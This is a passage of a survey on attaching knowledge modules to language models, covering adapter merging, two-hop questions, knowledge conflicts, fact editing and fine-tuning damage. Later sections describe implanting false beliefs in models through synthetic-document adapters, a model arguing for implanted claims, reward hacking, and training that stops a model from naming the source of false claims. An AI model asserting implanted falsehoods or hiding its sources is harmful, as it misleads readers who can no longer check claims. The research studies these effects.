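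Arrow then chooses among the residual adapters. On nine English tests, the base model, Phi-3, averaged 63.35%. Ordinary task adapters raised the average to 65.56% but lowered some scores, including those on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (from 81.5% to 80.0%), and the BBH reasoning problems (from 42.8% to 41.2%). With the subtraction, the average was 67.17%, and both of these scores exceeded the base model's. The gains over ordinary adapters were larger in German (3.9 points) and French (3.0 points). With Phi-2, an older model that is weak in German and French, the subtraction helped only in English.

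The subtraction helps, but it may not work by removing general knowledge. On the English tests, subtracting an adapter trained on French Wikipedia worked better than subtracting the English one (67.03% against 66.43%). If the surplus consisted of facts learned from English text, subtracting the English adapter should have worked better. The general adapters may instead capture some change that any training on encyclopedia articles produces. Bagherifard and colleagues tested only task adapters. A document adapter is meant to hold facts, so subtracting a Wikipedia adapter from it might remove some of them.

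A lower score doesn't always mean that knowledge is gone. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show that knowledge can survive even training that changes the original weights. They trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. Details such as home towns and employers came from one half of a list for group A and from the other half for group B. They then trained the model on new people whose details all came from B's half.

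Recall of facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as training continued, although no facts about group A appeared again, and then slowly declined. The initial, temporary loss is called spurious forgetting.

The collapse happens because questions about different people's home towns look much alike, so each training step on a new person also moves the model's internal vectors for all the old people in the same direction. In an invented example, the correct answer for someone in group A is Boston, which the model gives a score of 5. Other cities in A's half score 3, and cities in B's half score 2. If the shared movement adds 4 to every city in B's half, those cities score 6 and the model answers wrongly. Boston still scores higher than the other cities in A's half, and subtracting the 4 makes it the top answer again.

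Palit and colleagues did the equivalent in the trained model by subtracting the average change from its scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which do erase the fact. The recovery depends on normalization, a step in every transformer that rescales each vector to a fixed size. Because that size is fixed, a large shared movement leaves little room in the vector for what distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has to tell the new people apart, training shrinks the shared movement again.

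The same kind of masking occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model. When trained on invented people with random details, the model lost and then regained facts it already knew. When trained on real products and their manufacturers, it did not regain the old facts. A product's type is a clue to the type of company that makes it, so the shared movement stays useful and training does not undo it. Removing the single largest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The repair also removed some of the new facts.

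This result comes from one pretrained model with a billion weights, and the training altered the model itself instead of an adapter. If adapters cause the same shared movement, an operator might be able to repair a disruptive adapter by removing a single direction from it, which would take much less compute than retraining.

### Switching on several modules

GRAM's four modules allow 16 combinations, but only if the modules don't interfere with one another. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology papers with only its virology module on and then with all four on, and its score was about the same. The summed LoRA adapters did worse in every category when all four were on.

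GRAM never ran with all four modules on during training, and Roland and colleagues say they can't clearly explain why it works. One possibility is that GRAM's core sometimes trains with a module on and so learns to work with modules, whereas the adapters' base model is frozen before any adapter exists. FlexOlmo's separately trained experts also work together much better when each has trained alongside the same public expert. The GRAM test scored each subject separately, so it doesn't show whether the model can combine knowledge from two modules in one answer.

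Combining document adapters is harder. Rakotonirina and colleagues retrieved passages for each question and averaged the adapters of the documents they came from. When they retrieved three passages instead of one, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 23.5% on TechQA, a set of IT support questions, and from 34.5% to 4.9% on calculations from company reports. Cartridges, by contrast, kept a TechQA score of about 71% with ten passages instead of one, and their LongHealth score rose from 70.8% to 83.2%. The system places cartridges one after another in the KV cache, so each stays intact and the model can attend to the relevant one.

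Averaging weakens each adapter instead. Pulici and colleagues merged the adapters of 16 or more articles. When the article was in the prompt, the merged adapter kept 87% to 89% of the benefit of the article's own adapter. Without the article, it kept only 12% to 16%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A single adapter trained on all the articles kept 94%.

The arithmetic of averaging explains most of this pattern. If all 16 adapters improve the model's reading in the same way, averaging them preserves the improvement. But the facts of any one article come from a single adapter, and averaging reduces that adapter's effect to about a sixteenth.

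Su and colleagues' parametric RAG seems to contradict these findings, since summing three passage adapters improved results on HotpotQA. Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that its passages came from Wikipedia, which the base model had probably learned. The adapters may have helped the model recall facts it already knew. Most documents in their study were unfamiliar to the model, which averaged only 24.9% without the documents.

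*Latent Merger* (2026) combines a hypernetwork's internal vectors for several documents before generating a single adapter from them. This approach beat merging finished adapters on questions about several documents, with both hypernetworks tested (Charakorn and colleagues' and SHINE). The adapter stays the same size however many documents it covers.

### Connecting facts from two modules

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an invented person called Zint is married to Frosk, and Frosk lives in London. Suppose one adapter stores the marriage and another stores where Frosk lives. Answering "Where does Zint's spouse live?" requires both facts, the first to identify Frosk and the second to find where Frosk lives. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

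Chen and colleagues prove that adding such adapters together doesn't answer two-hop questions in a simplified transformer with one layer. The smallest change to the output weights that replaces one answer with another is

ΔW = (new answer − old answer) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the MLP's internal vector for the question. As with the cross-talk in Garcia and colleagues' simple memory, the change also affects other questions, in proportion to how much their vectors overlap with a.

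The two-hop question partly resembles both "Who is Zint's spouse?" and "Where does Frosk live?", so the model outputs a mixture of Frosk and London. It never uses Frosk to look up the address. Giving the adapters different weights could favour London in this tiny case, but this fails once the adapters hold several facts, because the question doesn't name Frosk and so nothing in it distinguishes Frosk's address from anyone else's.

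A network with many layers could in principle find Frosk in an early layer and the address in a later one, so the theorem doesn't show what real models do. Chen and colleagues therefore tested six models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights. They used real names with false facts, such as Barack Obama being married to Camila Alves, so the models couldn't already know the answers. With one adapter for spouses and one for homes, accuracy stayed below 10%, even with a prompt to reason step by step.

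Accuracy rose sharply when both adapters were also trained on worked examples about invented people and places. The examples included the intermediate step, naming the spouse before giving the home. The facts needed for the test were still in separate adapters.

| Extra practice during training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
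| Two-hop questions with only the final answer, both adapters | 1% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Written-out steps, home adapter only | 10.8% | 27.5% | 26.1% |
| Written-out steps, both adapters | 73.5% | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| Written-out steps for other pairs of relations, both adapters | 43.1% | 92.2% | 87.9% |

Writing out the step probably helps because it turns one two-hop question into two simple ones. Once the model has written "Camila Alves", it only has to say where Camila Alves lives, which is what the second adapter learned. The last row shows that the practice need not match the test exactly, since one adapter practised finding where someone's spouse studied and the other practised a parent–child relation followed by a home. Familiar names matter more, because the method worked much less well when the researchers swapped the roles, practising with real people and testing on invented ones.

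An operator can therefore keep related facts in separate adapters, but every adapter's training has to include the same kind of practice. One company can arrange this fairly easily, but it is harder for data owners who work independently.

One small adapter can hold the skill of following a chain of facts. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) trained an adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-8B on fictional questions with two to five hops. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 97.4%, and on six-hop questions, longer than any in training, it rose from 23% to 88%. The unmodified model got up to 81% right for some chain lengths, so presumably the fictional facts were in the prompt and the model didn't have to fetch each one from a different adapter. Chen and colleagues got weak results when only one adapter had the practice, which suggests that a separate reasoning adapter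 may not be enough for that.

Their tests also avoided the problem of finding the right modules, since there were only two. In a large collection, a search based on "Where does Zint's spouse live?" would find Zint's module but might never find Frosk's. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) reports this problem with a film database that had one adapter per entity. A question such as which films share a director with a given film needed facts that neither of the two selected adapters held, so putting both adapters' source facts in the prompt wouldn't have answered it either. A system that searches again partway through an answer, as Yue and colleagues' does, could load Frosk's module once the model has written Frosk's name.

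### Changing a fact that other answers depend on

Two-hop questions also show whether a correction reaches everything that depends on it. If an operator changes Zint's spouse from Frosk to someone who lives in Paris, the model's answer to where Zint's spouse lives should become Paris. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Yanan Niu, 2026) studied this in small transformers trained on about 40,000 invented facts. Some of the transformers had a shared memory of 128 small expert networks, which they accessed three times while processing each question.

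Niu first damaged the memory of a trained model. The two-hop questions combined facts in ways that had never appeared in training.

| Share of the memory's weights deleted | Single facts correct | Two-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |

After losing a quarter of its memory, the model could still recall almost every fact but lost a third of its ability to combine them. Errors in the two separate lookups can't explain this. With half the memory gone, each lookup should still succeed about 79% of the time and both about 63% of the time, yet the model answered almost no two-hop questions (those that combine two facts) correctly. Perhaps a damaged lookup still gives a vector close enough to the right answer for the model to name it, but too imprecise to use as the query for the next lookup. A test that asks only for single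 facts would miss most of this damage.

Niu then edited undamaged models, changing the first fact in a chain and counting how often the two-hop answer changed to match. The counts include only edits that had succeeded on the direct question. The models differed in whether they had the shared memory and whether they were looped, meaning that they ran the same few layers several times. The ranges cover five training runs of each design.

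| | Without shared memory | With shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0–3% | 71–96% |
| Looped transformer | 4–30% | 78–92% |

Niu found that the looped model with memory used the same expert for a fact whether the fact was the direct answer to a question or the second step of a chain, so one edit changed both. An ordinary transformer has no such shared place to edit, so it can give the new answer to the direct question and keep using the old fact elsewhere, much as the edited GPT-2 XL did with Canada's capital.

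The models are tiny and their world is artificial, and Niu doesn't claim that the result carries over to large pretrained models. Even in this favourable setting, the edits changed about 1.5% of unrelated facts. Among unrelated facts stored in the same expert as the edited fact, they changed between 5% and 50%, with the highest rates for facts whose internal vectors were most similar to that of the edited fact. Replacing the 128 experts with 13 larger ones, each holding about ten times as many facts, lowered the average success rate on two-hop questions from 86% to 78%.

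## What happens when a module contradicts the model?

Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022, and Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A language model whose training ended before that final learned that Argentina are the world champions. If an operator attaches a module with the new result, the module favours "Spain" while the model's weights still favour "Argentina". This is a knowledge conflict, where a module or prompt supplies one answer and the base model's weights supply another. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses this example and studies which answer the model gives.

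A model may still produce the old answer after a module is attached, because the module adds to the computation without removing the old fact. An adapter changes a weight matrix from W to W + AB, and W still pushes the output towards "Argentina". When the new result is in the prompt, attention can bring in "Spain" while the MLPs still add "Argentina". The network combines these influences into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to appear. Most modules can only shift the logits, though KGLM mostly avoided the problem by copying names and dates straight from its knowledge graph.

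### How often the supplied answer wins

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, such as who directed a certain film. In the simplest test, one false sentence came just before the question. In a harder test, the model first answered the question, and then the user presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. A smaller test, with 100 questions, told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. These are the percentages of answers that followed the false sentence, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views:

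| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

The first column is closest to how RAG works, and there the models nearly always followed the supplied text. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this, although GPT-5.5 got only 62% of the questions right without help and Claude 52%. In another version, where the prompt repeated the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 gave up correct answers 98% of the time and Claude 93%. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. So for text in the prompt, the instruction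 matters more than anything else in this study.

A plausible contradiction sways a model more than an absurd one. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified the answers each model gave consistently, then wrote passages that contradicted them. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2 was told to rely on its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

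That last score looks much worse than GPT-5.5's result under a similar instruction. The newer model may be better at this, but the tests also differed. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned of errors, and the false answers in that test were random picks of the right type, so they could be implausible. One named an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from datasets in which a question has more than one defensible answer. A model that switches to another defensible answer has disobeyed the instruction, but its answer isn't necessarily false.

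Larger models are more likely to give their stored answer when the prompt contradicts it. Fouilhé and colleagues put sentences such as "The capital of Poland is London" before questions to 31 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. Across six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between a model's size and how often it gave the stored answer was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is partly because small models often have no stored answer. The GPT-2 models, for example, couldn't name the author of any book in the test.

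Familiarity had a less consistent effect. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the stored answer clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text, but Qwen3 32B showed no such pattern. Later training also had mixed effects. It made the Qwen3 models give the stored answer less often, by 12.7 points on average, and one version of the Ministral models give it more often, by 20.9 points.

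The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. With Qwen3 14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of" changed how often the model gave its stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. With Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate of supplied answers from 29% to 93%, though the same filler often lowered it in other model families. A follow rate therefore depends on the prompt format as much as on the model, and an operator should measure it with the prompts the system will use.

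### When the new fact is in an adapter

There is much less evidence about modules made of weights. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* trained parametric RAG adapters on passages with key names replaced by false ones. Three small models gave the false answers more often with the adapters than without them, but putting the same passages in the prompt had a stronger effect. Using both had the strongest effect.

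An adapter may lose a conflict simply because it stores the new fact poorly. The same researchers wrote questions about news from 2025, which the models couldn't have learned in training. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8.5% of them correctly without help, 13.5% with the right adapters and 64.2% with the right passages in its prompt. It isn't clear why combining an adapter with a passage worked best in the conflict test. The adapter may have added its version of the fact or only helped the model read the passage, as Pulici and colleagues found with randomly chosen adapters. A random adapter would have been a useful control here too.

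Whether a model gives the new answer stored in an adapter also depends on how the question is worded. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) divided a set of false facts among five adapters and had a language model pick one adapter for each question. On a measure of how well the new answers carried over to reworded questions, ordinary LoRA training scored 45.4% and the paper's own method scored 61.9%.

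Reasoning from a new fact is harder than repeating it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports 60% to 75% accuracy when a question's premise added new information, and about 90% after fine-tuning. When the premise contradicted the model's stored knowledge, accuracy fell to nearly the 50% baseline, and fine-tuning improved it only slightly.

### Training a switch, and finding it inside the network

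One way to set whether a model prefers a passage or its own weights is to train it on counterfactual examples, in which the passage contradicts what the model has learned. In 2022, *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* used such examples to train models to follow relevant passages and ignore irrelevant ones. DisentQA, also from 2022, used them to train a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from its weights, so whoever uses the output can choose between them.

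Neither lets an operator choose whether the model follows a passage or its own knowledge. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) trains models to follow either one on instruction. Each example had a false passage, a question and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to consider nothing else. After training on 2,048 examples, Llama 3.1 8B and two models of similar size answered 85% to 95% of questions correctly under both instructions.

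They then looked for the switch inside the trained Llama model. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from a run with one instruction into a run with the opposite instruction was enough to reverse the answer. But the answer from the passage became likely only after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to encode which source to use, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

If the decision is a single either-or choice, one direction in the model's vectors might be enough to represent it. Minder and colleagues trained a vector u, of length 1, to find that direction at layer 16. They control the model by replacing the vector h at the last token of the prompt with

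h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

The first two terms remove the component of h along u, and the last term adds a new one whose value, c, the operator chooses. Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from its weights. Without a written instruction, this method scored 83% on the strict measure, compared with 95% for the written instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had never trained on the task, and scored 73% there. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each have their own similar direction.

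The control works better when the model can copy its answer from the passage than when it has to work the answer out. In one of the harder tests, the model was given 5 = 9 and had to compute (5 + 1)/2, which should then be 5. All the tests supplied the new information as text, but an adapter's facts reach the output through the weights, as the old facts do. A switch between passage and weights may therefore not distinguish the adapter's facts from the old ones.

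### Editing what the model represents about one person

A narrower method leaves the general preference alone and changes the vector for one person or thing. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, call their version REMEDI. In one of their examples, a prompt mentions Anita's law office, and the model GPT-J still writes that Anita is a nurse. REMEDI takes the vector for "Anita" at one layer and computes a replacement:

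z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

Here h_attr is the average of the model's vectors for the text that describes Anita. Training adjusts only W and b, with a loss that makes the desired continuation more likely and penalises changes to the predictions for other words. For well-known subjects, the loss also makes the old answer less likely. The trained W and b work for new people and descriptions, and the model's weights do not change.

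Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography and had it rank 28 occupations. GPT-J ranked the correct occupation first 55% of the time without REMEDI and 71% of the time with it. When the prompt contained only the person's first name, REMEDI raised accuracy from 5% to 66%, so the edit can also replace the biographical sentence.

A module that contradicts the model can change more than the operator asked for. In one experiment, researchers told GPT-J that the mathematician Leonhard Euler worked in opera. When the statement was in the prompt, the model still described a mathematician. When REMEDI inserted the statement, the model described an opera composer born in Venice. The statement specified only a new occupation, but the model also changed Euler's birthplace, which was actually Basel.

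### Amplifying what the module changes

Context-aware decoding needs no training and no access to the network's inner layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token, once with the supplied information and once without it. They then combine the two logits for every possible token:

new logit = (1 + a) × informed logit − a × uninformed logit

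When a is 0, this is ordinary generation. Suppose that only two answers are possible in the World Cup example, and that the model gives them these invented logits:

| | "Argentina" (old) | "Spain" (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Uninformed | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Combined, with a = 1 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

An answer's probability is exp(logit) divided by the sum of exp(logit) over both answers. The probability of "Spain" rises from about 0.38 with the informed logits alone to about 0.73 with the combined logits, which makes it the more likely answer.

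The new information had raised the logit for "Spain" by 1.0 and lowered the logit for "Argentina" by 0.5, and the formula applies that change a second time. Any a above one third would have reversed the result. If the information hadn't changed the logits, no value of a would have reversed it. The formula also amplifies the effect of a statement whether it is true or false.

Shi, Han and colleagues set a to 1 and tested the method on NQ-Swap, which replaces the correct answer in each question's passage with a random name. LLaMA 30B gave the swapped name 9.6% of the time with ordinary generation and 37.7% with the contrast. FLAN-T5 11B, which already followed passages well, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its score on the original passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. A follow-up, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), aims to prevent such losses. *Two Views, Two Strengths*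 (2026) also continues work on the basic method.

The same formula works for any module that an operator can switch off, since running the model without the module gives the uninformed logits. *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (Heisler, Sadri et al., 2025) applies it to LoRA adapters. The method also excludes any token that is much less likely under the adapted model than the most likely token, so that the subtraction can't promote nonsense. Both runs share one copy of the base model, which keeps the extra memory small.

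On school maths problems, Llama 2 7B with an adapter solved 27.1% with ordinary generation and 33.1% with the contrast. Phi-2's score rose from 41.2% to 43.1%. The gains on common-sense questions and on turning data into text were only about 0.1 points. These adapters held skills, and none of the tests involved a fact that contradicted the base model. Contrasting the model with the module on and off has therefore not yet been shown to work on knowledge conflicts, and it might do harm there because it amplifies everything the adapter changes. If an adapter mainly shortens answers, as seems likely for some of the passage adapters described earlier, the contrast would shorten them further.

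### Replacing the stored facts

An operator could avoid the conflict by removing the old fact from the weights, which weight editing tries to do in a trained model. ROME rewrites one MLP matrix, MEMIT spreads many such updates over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the updates to directions that should leave other facts unchanged. All three add a correction to weights that also hold many other facts.

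Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, replace the whole MLP instead. They calculate its weights directly from a list of facts. In their definition, an MLP g stores a fact if its output for the question's vector kᵢ matches the vector of the right answer better than that of any other answer:

g(kᵢ)·v_right > g(kᵢ)·vⱼ for every wrong answer j

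The first part of the MLP turns each question into a short code for its answer, and the second expands that code to full size. This design needs 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier construction. But an MLP that packs in more facts is harder for the rest of the transformer to use.

In a one-layer transformer, swapping in an MLP with new facts made the model output those facts accurately. With no further training, the loss on other tokens rose by about 3%. When the researchers changed 10% of the facts, the swap scored about twice as high as ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit on their combined measure of editing success. Garcia and colleagues later tested the same idea by swapping book authors.

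The comparison gives swapping an advantage, because the researchers adapted the transformer to get its facts from a replaceable MLP. ROME and its successors were built for large models not designed to be edited. In such a model, an operator can't yet replace an MLP without losing its other functions.

### Do edits change knowledge or word associations?

Even when an edit makes the model give the new answer, it may not have changed what most people would call knowledge. Niu and colleagues argue that ROME alters associations between words. Their edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Editing studies usually check whether the new answer appears, whether it survives rewording and whether unrelated answers stay the same. Niu and colleagues consider these tests too easy, and cite earlier work on facts that depend on the edited one. If an edit changes a person's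 university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that the person studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Editing methods scored about 90% on rewordings but only about 50% on such consequences. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, described in the previous section, small transformers without a shared memory had a similar weakness on two-step questions.

Niu and colleagues also argue that the methods work on grammar. With the procedure meant to locate facts, they also found BERT's neuron for plural words. Finding and editing a few neurons is therefore poor evidence that those neurons hold facts in particular. The grammar result doesn't show that facts are stored somewhere else, since the same weights could hold both facts and grammar.

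In one of their tests, a model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada should also name Canada when asked which country has Rome as its capital. This would be difficult for any store that looks up an answer from a question. In Dugan and colleagues' MLP, "Canada" is the key and "Rome" is the value, and the construction doesn't provide a lookup from value to key. A database record has the same limitation if the system searches only by entity and relation. An operator who corrects a fact in either kind of store may need to enter it in both directions.

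## Can the factual accuracy of the output be set?

A model can follow its module exactly and still be wrong, because the module may contain an error or leave out something the answer depends on. The system may also retrieve the wrong information from a correct module, as LMLM did when it queried for a year and got the name of a football club. The methods for settling knowledge conflicts don't prevent these errors, because they only make the output follow the module more closely. An operator who wants accurate answers has to keep errors out of the modules or control which claims reach the reader.

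### False claims in a module

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a base model rejects a false module because of what it already knows. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model first writes a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true, then writes about 40,000 news articles, textbook pages and other documents set in that world. The researchers mix these with as many ordinary web pages and train a LoRA adapter on them with next-token loss, so the false claim sits in a separable module.

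One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model about this directly and also had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To put the model under pressure, they told it in one test that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and in another they had a second model argue against the claim over several turns.

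When the claim was only in the prompt, the model used it in these tasks but often gave it up under pressure. AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method, did poorly on almost everything. With the adapter, the model kept asserting most of the claims and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3 32B.

Claims that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An operator who checks a module with only one kind of question could easily miss this inconsistency.

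Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. The classifiers labelled most of the implanted claims true and the facts they replaced false. A stricter classifier, trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods in Llama 3.1 8B, caught most of them but missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The errors in a real module are likely to be similarly plausible, such as a wrong date or a deal that fell through, so neither the model's reasoning nor a detector of this type is a reliable safeguard.

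It is harder to tell whether the model "believes" such a claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that the model may be playing a role, or may treat the claim as true only in some contexts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. Implanting this claim did not have the intended effect of preventing the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to reward hack.

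In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted to avoid training a new adapter for every claim, so they trained one copy of Qwen3 8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims. Each document's claim appeared in a marked part of the prompt, where they later put unfamiliar false claims. In one test, they stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked for a travel itinerary suited to the altitude.

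On simple questions, the original model used the false claim without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The claims held up less well under challenge than claims trained into the weights one at a time. But the models trained on a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the shared model kept most of that ability.

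The original model's behaviour is safer for readers because, when it went along with a false claim in the prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, so they could check the claim. Sutradhar and Roger reduced such mentions further by rewarding answers without them, though they acknowledge that this may have only taught the model to stop mentioning the source. An operator who trains a model to use its modules more fluently could accidentally remove the same warning.

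### When new facts damage old ones

A module that contains only true facts can still make the model less accurate about other things. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) showed that models trained on unfamiliar facts start to give wrong answers to questions they used to get right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this result and investigates its cause.

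Researchers asked Qwen2.5 1.5B each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it never was. They then trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on these rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts.

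| What training changed | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All weights, using known facts only | None offered | 95.8% |

The last row shows that the new facts cause the damage, not training itself. Restricting training to the attention layers prevents the damage, but the model learns almost none of the new facts, so this method is useless for building a knowledge module. LoRA didn't solve the problem either, as old-fact accuracy stayed between 78% and 84% at every rank the researchers tried. An operator can restore the old answers by detaching the adapter, but the errors remain while it is attached.

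Self-distillation worked much better. The researchers first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on all the facts with an extra term that keeps the model's predictions close to the copy's. In outline, the loss is

L = next-token loss + KL( p(frozen copy) ‖ p(current model) )

Accuracy on old facts then fell by only about 2 points, to 91%, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalizing how far the weights themselves moved gave no such benefit.

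*Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies in which models gave more invented answers after training on facts they didn't already know. The studies found this effect in short answers, long texts and instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes adding a small number of known facts late in training as a remedy.

The damage depends heavily on what the new facts are about. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places belonged to real countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points, while with codes it never fell by more than 4 points.

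This is the cross-talk described in the first section. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap. A code's vector overlaps less with Milan's. A module about a company's staff should therefore do more harm than one about part numbers, because staff names resemble many names the model has already learned.

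### How many facts an adapter can hold

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-1 adapters on the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, using different numbers of facts the model did not know. They tested recall with the same questions used in training. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which contains questions people tend to answer falsely.

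| New facts in the adapter | Recalled | MMLU | TruthfulQA (one correct option) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 100% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 57.9% | 29.4% |

The adapter could recall nearly all 3,000 facts, but the model's other answers got worse with far fewer. The harm didn't rise steadily with the number of facts, since ten facts lowered MMLU scores more than 500 did. With ten facts, the model began to repeat a few answers. Its most common answer changed from "Animalia", given 661 times, to the French town of Alençon, given 9,393 times.

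The adapters also reduced refusals. The original model declined to answer 3,189 times, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". The count fell to 758 with one new fact in the adapter and to zero with ten. Every training example had a definite answer, so the model probably learned to always give one.

Extra training examples had their own drawbacks. Adding ten rewordings of each question kept recall of the 3,000 facts at 99% but lowered the MMLU score to 44.1%. Adding ten known facts for each new one reduced the share of other answers that got worse, from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the adapter then recalled only 48% of the new facts.

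Lack of storage capacity can't explain the damage. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity by training adapters on sequences of random tokens. A sequence of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, any improvement in predicting them must come from storage. On a very small model, LoRA adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per weight, and adapters on MLP layers held about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on attention layers. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models held 2 to 2.5 bits per weight.

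A rank-1 adapter on all the MLP matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.77 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold 3.5 million bits, or nearly 1,200 for each of 3,000 facts. A four-token name needs at most about 68 bits. The estimate is rough because facts aren't random tokens and Tan and colleagues trained for much longer, but the margin is large. An operator deciding how much to put in one adapter should therefore watch the model's other answers, which can get worse while recall of the new facts stays near 100%.

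### Filtering text before the model uses it

Some systems check a module's output before the base model receives it. *Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes one for models that users can reach only through a company's interface. A knowledge card is a small language model, with 1.3 billion weights in this paper, trained on one source such as medical papers, legal contracts or Wikipedia. Given a question, it generates a passage of background text. Anyone can add or remove a card, because the cards share no weights with the main model.

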